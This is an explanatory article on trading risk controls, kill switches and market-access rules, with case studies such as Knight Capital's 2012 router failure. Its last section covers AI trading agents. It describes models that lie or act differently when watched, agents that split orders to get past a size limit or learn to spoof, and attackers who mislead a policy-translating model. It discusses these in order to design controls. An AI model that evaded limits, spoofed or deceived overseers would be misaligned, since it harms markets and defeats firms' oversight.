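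Bands do little to stop errors at ordinary prices. A faulty program that buys shares in hundreds of companies at 2 percent above their recent prices may never cause a pause, and neither the bands nor the market-wide breaker limits how many shares it buys. Citigroup's basket caused a fall of just over 4 percent in Europe, and a fall of that size in the S&P 500 would not have halted the US market.

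A halt is also a crude remedy when one firm is at fault. It stops every other firm from trading the stock, and the faulty program can start again when trading resumes unless somebody has found it and switched it off during the halt.

The bands can also fail. On 3 June 2024, a technical fault in the bands published by one of the two data processors led to halts in about 40 stocks listed on the NYSE's exchanges. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which had been trading at more than $600,000, appeared to fall to $185.10. With a correct band, no ordinary trade could have taken place at that price. The NYSE had to cancel the trades afterwards, although bands are meant to make such cancellations unnecessary.

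Because every venue uses the same published bands, they are hard to evade, but one fault can affect the whole market. A broker's own price check could still have rejected an order to sell Berkshire at $185. But brokers that get their quotes from the processor that publishes the bands would lose both protections if the fault also affected quotes.

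## Detecting and stopping a faulty system

A trading halt stops everyone, whereas a kill switch targets the program or firm at fault. The switch cancels a system's open orders and blocks new ones. Both steps are necessary because the program could replace cancelled orders a millisecond later, and any orders left open at the exchange could still execute.

### At the algorithm, the firm and the exchange

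Stopping a single algorithm is the least disruptive option because the rest of the firm keeps trading, but somebody has to know which algorithm is at fault. Trading software can help narrow the choice. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for a trading platform, describes a screen where users can cancel orders by algorithm, trader, customer, account or contract, and must then confirm the request.

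A firm-wide kill switch cancels the firm's orders at every venue and blocks new ones. Staff can use it before finding the fault, but it also stops customers' orders and programs that are working properly. The crudest version is to disconnect from the exchange, which stops new orders but can leave existing ones active. Some exchanges therefore offer "cancel-on-disconnect", which cancels a member's orders when its connection drops. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends this control.

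An exchange's kill switch is useful when a firm's own systems have failed. In 2019 the options exchange Nasdaq MRX added one that members operate through a web page. The exchange explained in its filing (SEC, 2019) that the web page does not depend on the member's own technology. Members previously had to send a message through their order connection, which cancelled orders but not a market maker's quotes.

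An exchange's switch works only at that exchange, so a firm with orders at five venues needs five switches, or its own system that reaches all of them. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested using simulations to explore whether markets need something similar across all firms, in case faulty AI models cause a collapse.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

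Even a kill switch at the exchange can act too late to prevent some trades. Nasdaq MRX processes the request in the same queue as orders, so anything that arrived earlier can still trade against the member's orders.

A kill switch also does not undo completed trades. Suppose a program is buying $10 million of bank shares and selling $10 million of other bank shares, so that a fall in the whole industry would cost the firm little. After the program has bought $8 million and sold $3 million, someone uses the kill switch, which cancels the orders that would have completed the hedge. The firm now has $5 million of unhedged bank shares, and a 4 percent fall in bank shares costs it $200,000.

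Stopping a market maker affects other traders too, because its bids and offers disappear. Nasdaq MRX still holds market makers to their daily quoting obligations after they use the switch, and it can discipline them for falling short.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which simulated markets with hundreds of AI trading agents, recommends against having the switch sell the leftover positions as well. It concludes that an agent that reaches a hard limit should stop trading without selling its positions. If many agents sold at once, they could deepen the fall that had pushed them to their limits. A single firm has another reason to wait, since an automatic sale could get rid of good positions along with the mistaken ones.

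### The EU rule on kill functions

Article 12 of RTS 6, officially the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), requires a trading firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including clients' orders, at any or all venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which allows it to cancel only the orders from a particular source.

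According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm can use a combination of switches and procedures rather than a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. A firm with four trading systems can have four switches, but if a different person operates each one, all four people have to be reachable at any moment.

Article 12 covers only cancelling orders, and other articles deal with the program that sends them. Under Article 15, the firm must count how many times a strategy repeats and automatically disable the system after a set number. Article 14 requires a policy for using the kill function, arrangements for shutting systems down without disrupting the market, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. Article 16 requires alerts within five seconds of a problem.

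RTS 7 requires exchanges to have their own kill function. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires them to use it when a member asks because it can't delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the exchange or the regulator suspends someone. A clearing member, the firm that guarantees another firm's trades, can also ask the exchange to suspend that firm's access.

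US Rule 15c3-5 has no separate provision on kill switches. The SEC relied on the rule's general duty to manage risk when it dealt with a firm whose staff had no instructions on when to disconnect.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The firm, Knight Capital, accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in listed US stocks in 2011 and 2012. Its router, SMARS, handled at least 1 percent of all trading in those stocks. On 1 August 2012 the NYSE was due to start a programme for individual investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part.

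Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

By then, Power Peg had no working check to stop it from sending orders indefinitely. It had originally counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped sending child orders when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

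Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which began sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

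In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order and 1,500 trades a second, each for about 100 shares. The SEC's hypothetical algorithm from two years earlier sent fewer orders per second, at 1,000, than the faulty code made trades.

Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion short in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors were also affected, as Knight made up more than half of the trading in 37 of the stocks and their prices moved by more than 10 percent. The following July, Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

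### Why Knight's controls did not act

The first warning was a series of 97 automated emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight employees from about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, meant for trading before the open, had run into the same installation mistake.

Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault. A message about a function that had been out of use for nine years should have puzzled anyone who recognised the name, but the emails were a poor alarm because staff were not expected to read them.

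The checks ahead of the router applied only to the 212 original orders. Knight also had a price cap, which kept an order's limit price within 9.5 percent of the best quote when the router received the order. But the cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the open, which included all 212.

The cap would not have helped much anyway. As the SEC noted, it could not stop faulty orders in a stock whose price had moved by less than 9.5 percent. Knight could have built up large unwanted positions in many of the 154 stocks without reaching the cap.

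The most relevant limit was on an internal account called the 33 Account, which received trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. The unwanted shares therefore accumulated there. The account had a gross limit of $2 million, counting purchases and short sales together, and the unwanted positions eventually exceeded 3,000 times that amount. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and it had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block one either.

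One of Knight's trading groups had certain strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. But Knight, like Citigroup with its basket limit, had not extended a suitable control to the part of the business that failed.

That left Knight relying on staff to watch PMON, its main monitoring tool, which displayed positions after trades had happened. Senior staff noticed the problem almost at once, when they saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account at the open. But PMON sent no alerts and did not display limits, so viewers had to remember that this account was supposed to stay below $2 million. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning. The account collected positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones had come from.

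Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade, and at one point removed the new code, an obvious suspect, from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common repair, but here it spread the eighth server's fault to the other seven, because the previous version contained Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag that switched it on.

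Knight had a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce live quotes on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted the hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could also send orders by mistake.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule and also faulted the chief executive's certificate. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. Knight had mainly confirmed that its existing controls worked as designed, which would not have revealed that the router lacked a control.

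### If the $2 million limit had worked

A rough calculation illustrates how much the missing connection mattered, assuming that the positions grew at an even pace and that the 33 Account started empty.

$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

$6.65 billion ÷ 45 minutes = about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second

$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second = 0.8 seconds

The table extends this illustration to slower responses. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions, and the last column applies that percentage throughout. This probably overstates the losses from an early stop, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it as the morning went on.

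| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds (the $2 million limit) | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| 5 seconds (the EU's deadline for an alert) | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 14 minutes (Citigroup's time to cancel) | $2.1 billion | $143 million |
| 45 minutes (the actual case) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

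A limit of $2 million may have been too low for an automatic stop. If harmless unmatched trades often took the account past that level, the router would have stopped on ordinary mornings and somebody would soon have raised the limit. The SEC did not report how often the account passed $2 million in this way. But connecting the limit to order entry mattered far more than setting it precisely, because even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, with an estimated loss of $7 million.

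Knight's router lacked a check on the running total of child orders. This check would have been even better than a position limit, because it would rarely interfere with proper trading. ESMA expects firms to use it specifically to catch loops like Knight's. The position limit would still be useful as a backstop for faults that nobody had thought to check for.

### Automatic triggers and human decisions

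*Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021), written from a practitioner's point of view, recommends automating controls at every stage of an order's life. It reserves manual commands and "panic" buttons for shutting down the whole system or its exchange connections. Knight's case strongly supports automating controls, since its staff saw the positions but couldn't stop the trading in time.

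The case for leaving a full shutdown to people is that a false alarm would be expensive, because it would stop customers' orders and leave hedges incomplete across the firm. False alarms are also most likely in turbulent markets, when several firms could reach their limits at once and withdraw their bids just as sellers needed them.

Blocking one router or strategy is less disruptive and easy to reverse, so the firm can let a program do it. For a full shutdown, the firm could alert a person and stop trading automatically unless that person confirms within 30 seconds that the trading is intentional. At its pace, Knight would have added $74 million of unwanted positions in those 30 seconds. The firm would have to ask someone other than the trader who sent the orders, because Citigroup's trader confirmed a mistaken basket twice in less than a minute.

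### When to stop

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Written conditions are useful because few people want to be responsible for shutting down a profitable business over a false alarm. A firm might require a stop when any of the following happens:

- The router sends out more shares than customers have ordered.
- An error account passes its limit.
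- The monitoring system falls behind, so that nobody can trust its figures.
- Nobody can explain an unusual position within a minute.

None of these controls requires anyone to know what has gone wrong. Knight's staff tried to find the fault first, although turning off the whole router would have stopped the orders whichever server was responsible. Doing so would have interrupted about 1 percent of US stock trading, which other brokers could have handled.

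A simple comparison of costs can help set the threshold. Knight lost an average of $10.2 million a minute. If shutting down the router for ten minutes had cost $500,000 in lost business (an invented figure), spending another minute investigating would have made sense only if the chance of a serious fault was below about 5 percent:

5% × $10.2 million = $510,000

Staff couldn't have known the exact rate of loss at the time, but a huge, unexplained position in an error account should have raised anyone's estimate well above 5 percent.

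### Who may stop it

The person who notices a fault may not have the authority to act on it. The PRA (2018) therefore expects a firm's governance rules to assign ownership of its kill switches. Under RTS 6, compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to contact someone who does. The firm must also test its emergency contact procedures, including those used outside trading hours.

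Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it as it trades. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent. It also doubts that an IT department has the authority to challenge a trader, which makes Knight's reliance on its technology team look weak. ESMA expects a firm that uses an outside company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

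It makes sense to let many people stop a system but only a few restart it, because a mistaken restart can bring back the original fault, while a mistaken stop usually loses some business. Existing rules already tend to make restarting harder than stopping. Under RTS 6, only a designated staff member may turn a system back on after it shuts itself down for repeating a trade too often. A Nasdaq MRX member can use the kill switch with a single message, but to trade again it must call the exchange and have exchange staff re-enable its access.

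### How to restart

RTS 6 requires procedures for resuming trading but does not set out a sequence. A careful firm could take these steps:

1. **Confirm the stop.** Staff compare the firm's record of open orders with each exchange's, because some orders may have executed before the cancellation took effect and others may have survived it.
2. **Deal with the positions.** Traders complete the hedges worth keeping and sell the unwanted shares gradually. They need a separate system for this, since the faulty one is off.
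3. **Find the fault away from the market.** Engineers reproduce it on a test system, where a wrong guess does no damage. RTS 6 already requires firms to keep their testing separate from live trading.
4. **Check the repair.** A second person verifies the installation on every server. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of this kind could have prevented the Knight disaster.
5. **Start small.** The firm begins with one server, a few stocks and low limits, and raises the limits only when its own records match the exchanges'.

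Before the last step, the firm should cancel the orders that built up during the shutdown or ask customers to confirm them. A customer who wanted to buy at 9:35 may have gone to another broker by 10:30, so releasing the whole backlog could create a new set of unwanted trades.

The kill switch also needs testing, preferably under heavy load, when the firm is most likely to use it. RTS 6 requires firms to test their trading systems and controls every year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Such a test can expose weaknesses like PMON's delays on 1 August. ESMA also recommends that firms consider a new test whenever they change the logic of their kill switch.

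## Making a firm answerable for its controls

A sensible firm might build limits, alarms and kill switches to protect its own money, even if no rule required them. Rule 15c3-5 makes the firm answerable to outsiders for these controls. The firm must describe them in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC or an exchange can penalise the firm for a badly designed control, even if no order has gone wrong.

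Under this system, a firm must have people review its controls rather than each order. The SEC estimates that this takes an average firm about 160 hours a year, according to PRIA's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025). At five seconds an order, a reviewer could check 115,200 orders in that time, which the SEC's hypothetical faulty algorithm would send in under two minutes. Reviewing the controls is a much more effective use of those hours, provided that the reviewers ask the right questions.

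### What the firm must write, review and sign

Examiners can compare the written description with the firm's actual systems, and the firm's own staff can use it as a starting point for their reviews. Under the SEC's record-keeping rules, a firm must keep the description while it is in use and for three years afterward, and must keep the record of each review for three years.

Paragraph (e) requires the firm to review its "business activity" in connection with market access to ensure that the controls are effective overall. The review should therefore begin with how the firm trades. A firm that has added a router or a new kind of customer since last year may need a new check, even if all its existing checks still work. The firm must also have written procedures for the review and promptly fix any problems it finds.

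The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Few chief executives can inspect trading software themselves, so they rely on what other people report. But having to sign gives them a reason to question those people first.

The EU's RTS 6 requires a firm's risk management staff to write an annual validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) to audit the report, and its senior management to approve it. This gives people outside the trading desks a larger role than the US rule guarantees.

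### Knight's paperwork

In March 2012, less than five months before Knight's router flooded the market with orders, the firm's chief executive signed a certificate stating that it had "processes" to comply with the rule. The certificate should have stated that the firm's controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive had not noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar error. The SEC still found a violation, because a firm can have a process for complying and still have inadequate controls.

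Correcting the wording would have achieved little, because all nine people wrongly believed that Knight's controls complied with the rule.

Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete. The first version listed the firm's systems and only some of the controls. A fuller draft in September 2011 left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. The January 2012 draft still omitted the market making desk that had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October. Knight added that desk in July 2012, nearly a year after the deadline. The chief executive had signed knowing that revisions were pending.

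Knight's reviews were weak too, since staff mostly listed the controls the firm already had. Employees disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that they existed. The procedure for judging whether controls were reasonable did not cover firm-wide capital thresholds or duplicate orders. A senior member of the business unit also had to approve the reviewers' work, which gave the people under review a say in the result.

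A review of what would stop each system if it malfunctioned would have shown that the router's only safeguard was an employee watching a screen.

As part of the settlement, Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, routers, capital thresholds and response to incidents. The consultant had to send the same report to Knight and the SEC, and if Knight objected to a recommendation, it had to propose an alternative with the same aim. The review probably did more for Knight's controls than the $12 million penalty, because it required someone outside the firm to look for gaps in them.

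The SEC found that Merrill Lynch, whose reviews had confirmed that its very high limits worked as designed, had also failed to certify its controls as required in both 2013 and 2014. Merrill's errors disrupted the market at least 15 times, and its $12.5 million penalty was then the largest under the rule.

### Other cases under the rule

On 20 August 2013, a software configuration error caused Goldman Sachs to send about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. The firm had just introduced a system to match its internal options orders with clients' orders, according to the SEC (2015). About 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the market's opening.

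Goldman had internal circuit breakers to block such orders, but an employee in its monitoring unit lifted them by hand. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he believed he had the authority and that no one objected. Goldman paid $7 million to settle the SEC's charges.

An employee also released the order in a more recent case. On 7 March 2025, a UBS client sent a market order for 100,000 warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price. The warrants were on offer at about 4 cents each, so the order should have cost roughly $4,100. According to Cboe's *In the Matter of UBS Securities LLC*, a soft block paused the order because it was large for that warrant, and UBS staff then released it.

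UBS had designed its system to skip the remaining checks on an order released this way. Staff could have set a maximum price by hand, but UBS did not require it, and the exchanges' price bands do not cover warrants. The software split the order into child orders and based each one's limit price on the latest quote. The limits rose with the offers, and some warrants traded at more than $4,500. A single warrant at that price cost more than the client should have paid for all 100,000. The exchanges cancelled every trade at 4 cents or more over a four-minute period.

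UBS agreed to pay $15,000, plus another $15,000 to a sister exchange, in a settlement Cboe lists under 5 August 2026. The soft block had correctly flagged an unusual order, but the firm switched off all the later controls because one employee had approved it.

A firm can also break the rule without any erroneous order. Global Execution Brokers set credit thresholds for its broker-dealer clients with a formula that left out the clients' financial condition, so some thresholds were far higher than the clients could afford. FX News Group's *Cboe imposes $75k fine on Global Execution Brokers* mentions no loss or mistaken trade. Cboe lists the settlement under 31 March 2026.

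### Do the fines change behaviour?

Suppose repairing a weak control would cost a firm $100,000 (an invented figure). If the fine were the firm's only concern, the repair would be worthwhile only if the chance of being fined were greater than $100,000 divided by the fine.

| Fine | Chance of a penalty needed to justify the repair |
|---|---|
| $12.5 million (Merrill Lynch) | 0.8% |
| $75,000 (Global Execution Brokers) | Never worthwhile |
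| $30,000 (UBS) | Never worthwhile |

The smaller fines are low compared with the SEC's own estimate of compliance costs. PRIA's figures come to about $92,000 a year for an average firm, three times what UBS paid. The six penalties the SEC had listed by September 2016 total $42.9 million, slightly less than one year's estimated compliance costs for the whole industry.

Firms also want to avoid trading losses. Knight lost 38 times as much from the error as it paid in the penalty, and the threat of such a loss should have been enough to make any firm careful. It didn't help because Knight had not noticed the gap in its controls, and the threat of a larger fine would not have helped for the same reason.

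Fines matter more when someone other than the broker bears the loss. For example, Morgan Stanley raised Rochdale's limit without good reason, but Rochdale lost the money. Without the threat of a fine, a broker in that position has less reason to spend money on better controls.

Several firms have broken the rule again after paying a penalty. UBS had paid $120,000 in November 2021 over its controls on erroneous orders. Cboe's *Disciplinary Decision* (2022) records that Global Execution Brokers paid $10,000 under the rule in August 2022. The firm's next violation covers a period that began that December.

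The worst example is Cowen, now part of TD Securities. In September 2023 it settled with four self-regulatory bodies over its limits on order size and its failure to review traders' overrides of soft blocks. It told them it had fixed these problems or was fixing them. FindKnowDo reports that the firm had not fixed them and later agreed to pay $225,000 across two related matters. FX News Group reports that the firm still lacked any proper review of overrides as late as July 2025. It also reports that the firm had no relevant disciplinary history, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 settlements.

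These cases show that small fines often fail, but they don't establish the rate, because a list of repeat offenders leaves out firms that paid once and improved. Investigations can also change behaviour before any fine. Merrill cut its highest limits after the SEC began investigating, and Citigroup added its missing blocks within two weeks of its error, two years before the fines.

The likelihood of a penalty may matter as much as its size, because firms have less reason to fear a penalty when they expect fewer cases. FINRA brought more than 1,300 actions against broker-dealers in 2015 and less than a third as many in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). That count covers every kind of violation, so we can't tell from it whether enforcement of the market access rule fell by as much.

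### A list of checks or a set of principles

The futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed a detailed rule and then chose a looser approach. The proposal, Regulation AT, was issued in November 2015 and would have required pre-trade controls at trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades, and exchanges. It would also have required some firms that traded only for themselves to register, and it would have introduced requirements for algorithm testing and annual reports on controls.

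The most disputed provision of Regulation AT, the CFTC's proposed rule on automated trading, would have let the CFTC and the Department of Justice inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms regarded that code as their most valuable secret. The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016, but critics still objected, and the agency withdrew it in June 2020.

That December, the CFTC adopted three principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must apply its own pre-trade controls to every electronic order, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC did not specify which controls an exchange should use. Brokers that clear futures trades still have a separate duty to screen customers' orders against risk limits.

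Supporters of the principles argued that exchanges understand their own markets and can update their controls as technology changes, whereas a detailed rule soon goes out of date. Knight's inventory gives their argument some support, because a list of required checks can encourage a firm to tick them off without considering what else might go wrong.

Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, objecting that exchanges were already doing most of what the principles required, so little would change. An exchange also competes for the business of the firms it would have to restrain, and it can't add up a firm's exposure across other exchanges. The principles don't require a trading firm's chief executive to sign anything.

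The SEC's rule is less rigid than the contrast suggests, because it combines a list of checks with a general duty to manage risk. In the Knight case, the list made it easy to establish that the firm had no functioning capital threshold. The general duty covered the careless software installation and the lack of emergency instructions, which the list does not mention. The SEC's version is better for having a list, because an examiner can verify that a firm meets that minimum, but it still needs the general duty to deal with failures that nobody predicted.

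### Has the rule reduced errors?

The SEC expected price checks to keep erroneous orders out of the market, so that exchanges would have to cancel fewer trades. There is no good public evidence on whether this happened. The rule ended naked access, but nobody knows how many errors that prevented.

The best evidence of a wider benefit concerns trading costs. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* examined the last stage of the rule, which took effect in November 2011 and required brokers to check clients' orders against credit and capital thresholds. The checks delayed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Market makers then had more time to update their quotes, and trading conditions improved.

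For instance, a market maker might be offering a stock at $20.05 when news arrives that makes it worth $20.20. A fast trader who buys before the offer changes gains 15 cents a share at the market maker's expense. Market makers charge everyone slightly more to cover such losses, and can charge less when the losses are rarer. This benefit came from slowing orders down rather than catching mistakes, and it may have shrunk since then because checks now add only millionths of a second.

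The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is generally sceptical of regulation, argued that the industry had already begun to regulate naked access itself, and that the SEC had not explained how much its rule would add or properly compared it with alternatives. That is a fair criticism of the SEC's analysis, but it doesn't show that self-regulation would have worked, since brokers were competing for customers who wanted fewer checks.

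The rule's effect on errors is hard to isolate because much else changed at about the same time. Exchanges introduced single-stock circuit breakers in June 2010 and price bands in April 2013, and both also limit the damage from a mistaken order. The rule applied to all broker-dealers with market access, so there is no similar group of US firms to compare them with. Many broker-dealers already had some of the checks, so the rule may have changed little for them.

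The public record is also a poor measure of errors. Knight's disaster and Merrill's 200 or so petitions to cancel trades came after the rule took effect, so the rule did not eliminate serious mistakes, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Regulators could learn much more if firms had to report in each annual review how many orders their checks rejected and how many of those the senders later confirmed as mistakes.

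## Putting an AI trading agent behind the same checks

A broker-dealer's pre-trade controls work the same way no matter who or what wrote the order. If a person, a fixed algorithm and a language model each submit an order to buy 2,000 shares at $2, the orders contain the same kinds of data (a stock, a quantity, a price and an account), so every check gives the same result for all three. A firm could put an AI agent behind its existing controls without rewriting them, and Rule 15c3-5 would apply to every order the agent sent.

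For the same reason, the controls still can't detect an order's purpose. If the language model places an order to push up the price of shares it is about to sell, the order passes.

Unlike a fixed algorithm, a language model can write out its reasons for a firm to check, but an agent's account of its own purpose is weak evidence of that purpose. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of research on AI trading agents, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) note that a firm needs structured decision logs to ensure that such explanations match what the agent does. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, 2026).

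A language model agent can also change its orders in response to a rejection. If the size limit is 10,000 shares, a simple program that wants 30,000 may keep resending the same order. An agent that receives the rejection message can send three orders for 10,000 instead. It may do this without intending to evade the limit, because splitting an order is an ordinary way to get it filled. Running totals across orders therefore matter even more for an agent than for a fixed algorithm. The firm also has to prevent the agent from changing the limit settings or overriding soft blocks.

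### What AI agents do at trading firms

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. The trading agents that Xia and colleagues describe take in prices, news and sometimes charts, store past decisions in memory, reason about what to trade, and turn the answer into orders. The results feed into the next decision. Some designs divide this work among several models with different roles.

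There is plenty of research on these agents, but much of it doesn't involve real trading. Xia and colleagues collected 185 studies up to September 2026, of which 80 tested systems that produced trades and then measured the results, often on historical data. Only 47 of the 80 stated their transaction costs, which can turn a profitable strategy into a losing one. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, found few audited records of AI trading with real money and no public evidence that any general AI method earns lasting profits after costs. In their view, a platform that accepts an agent's orders has shown that the agent can connect to it, but not that the agent operates safely.

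Financial firms use AI agents widely but rarely let them trade. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA in October 2026, 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the figures, which overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
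| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9 percent expected to use agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

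Charles Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion of client assets, blocks unauthorised outside agents that try to log in on customers' behalf. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026) reports that Schwab's chief executive objects less to AI than to agents that use a customer's password outside the firm's control. Schwab plans a separate channel through which outside models can read balances and research but cannot perform risky operations such as transfers. The channel resembles the market access rule's check on who may use a firm's systems. It limits the kinds of action an agent can take, whereas a credit threshold limits the amount.

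### Checks outside the model

A firm that lets an agent trade can try to train the model to behave well, or it can put controls between the model and the market. The controls still work when the training fails. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of such controls. The first sits beside each model and enforces constraints within milliseconds. The second combines data from all of a firm's models, the third lets regulators look for patterns across firms, and the fourth belongs to independent auditors.

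The paper illustrates the design with agents that learn to spoof, which means placing orders they intend to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Suppose an agent wants to buy a stock cheaply. It offers 5,000 shares for sale just above the market price, other traders take this as a sign of heavy selling and lower their prices, and the agent cancels the offer and buys. The offer to sell passes every check on price and size. A control beside the model might notice the cancellation, and the firm's layer might link it to the purchase, even if a second agent made that purchase. In the case study, the controls isolate the behaviour as it happens. However, the paper is an argument for a design, and no firm has shown that the whole system works in a real market.

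Each layer of checks can contain anything from a fixed rule to another AI agent. An AI check could look for the purpose behind a trade, which a numerical limit can miss, but it would lack some of the predictability that makes limits useful. Rashie (2026) argues in *Type-Checked Compliance* that an AI filter is unacceptable even if it blocks 99.9 percent of forbidden trades, because the firm can't guarantee that it will block the rest.

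In the SEC's example of 120,000 faulty orders, such a filter would let through 120 orders worth $720,000 in total, instead of $720 million. That large improvement depends on the filter's mistakes being independent. But the faulty orders are nearly identical, so a filter that misjudges one could misjudge all of them. A fixed limit on the running total doesn't have this weakness, which is a better reason than Rashie's for keeping one behind any AI filter.

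### An order that needs a proof

Rashie instead proposes requiring a mathematical proof that each order complies with the firm's limits. The proposal uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the steps before it.

To set up the system in advance, the firm's compliance officer writes a policy in English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Aristotle, an AI model from Harmonic AI, translates the policy into Lean code. If Lean finds an error, Aristotle uses the error message to repair the code.

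The second stage begins when an agent tries to trade, for instance by sending a market order for 50,000 Apple shares. A program called the orchestrator intercepts the order, adds current figures such as the firm's available capital, and turns the result into a statement for Lean to check. With $10 million of capital and a trade worth $900,000, the statement is:

$900,000 ≤ 10% × $10,000,000

If the kernel verifies a proof of the statement, the order goes to the market. Otherwise the system blocks the order and logs the failure, even if the only problem is that the software couldn't find a proof.

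An ordinary program can compare two numbers as reliably as a Lean proof can. Lean would be more useful for proving something about every possible sequence of orders, such as that exposure can never pass the credit threshold. Rashie describes how Amazon Web Services did something similar with Cedar, its language for computer access permissions. Amazon used Lean to prove that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one that permits it, whatever order the rules come in.

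### What the proof assumes

A proof about an order is only as good as the translation of the policy. The English policy above could mean that no single trade may exceed 10 percent of capital, or that all the day's trades together may not. In Lean, the two readings might look like this:

```
def eachTrade (value capital : Int) : Prop :=
  10 * value ≤ capital

def wholeDay (spent value capital : Int) : Prop :=
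  10 * (spent + value) ≤ capital
```

Lean reports no error because both definitions are valid. The first would let an agent at a firm with $10 million make 1,000 trades of $900,000 each, for a total of $900 million, and prove that every one complied. The second would allow only one of those trades. Aristotle's repairs help with contradictions and faulty logic, but they can't show which definition the compliance officer meant.

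Rashie names the translation as the system's main vulnerability, mostly because attackers could exploit it. They could use misleading text to make Aristotle give a forbidden action the symbol for a permitted one, and Lean would then approve it. The proposed defence is a fixed table that links each financial term to one symbol. This would make translations more consistent, but someone would still have to check that the table and the policy were correct.

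The system also relies on the orchestrator's figures, such as its estimate of a market order's value. On the morning of Citigroup's mistaken basket, a broken price feed made one field on the trader's screen show a value of −58,000,000. Given that figure, Lean would correctly prove that the basket was below the limit.

The proof wouldn't prevent other known failures either. Merrill Lynch's limit of 5 million shares would have been just as useless written in Lean. At Knight Capital, a proof for each customer order would have covered the 212 genuine orders but none of the millions that the router then generated.

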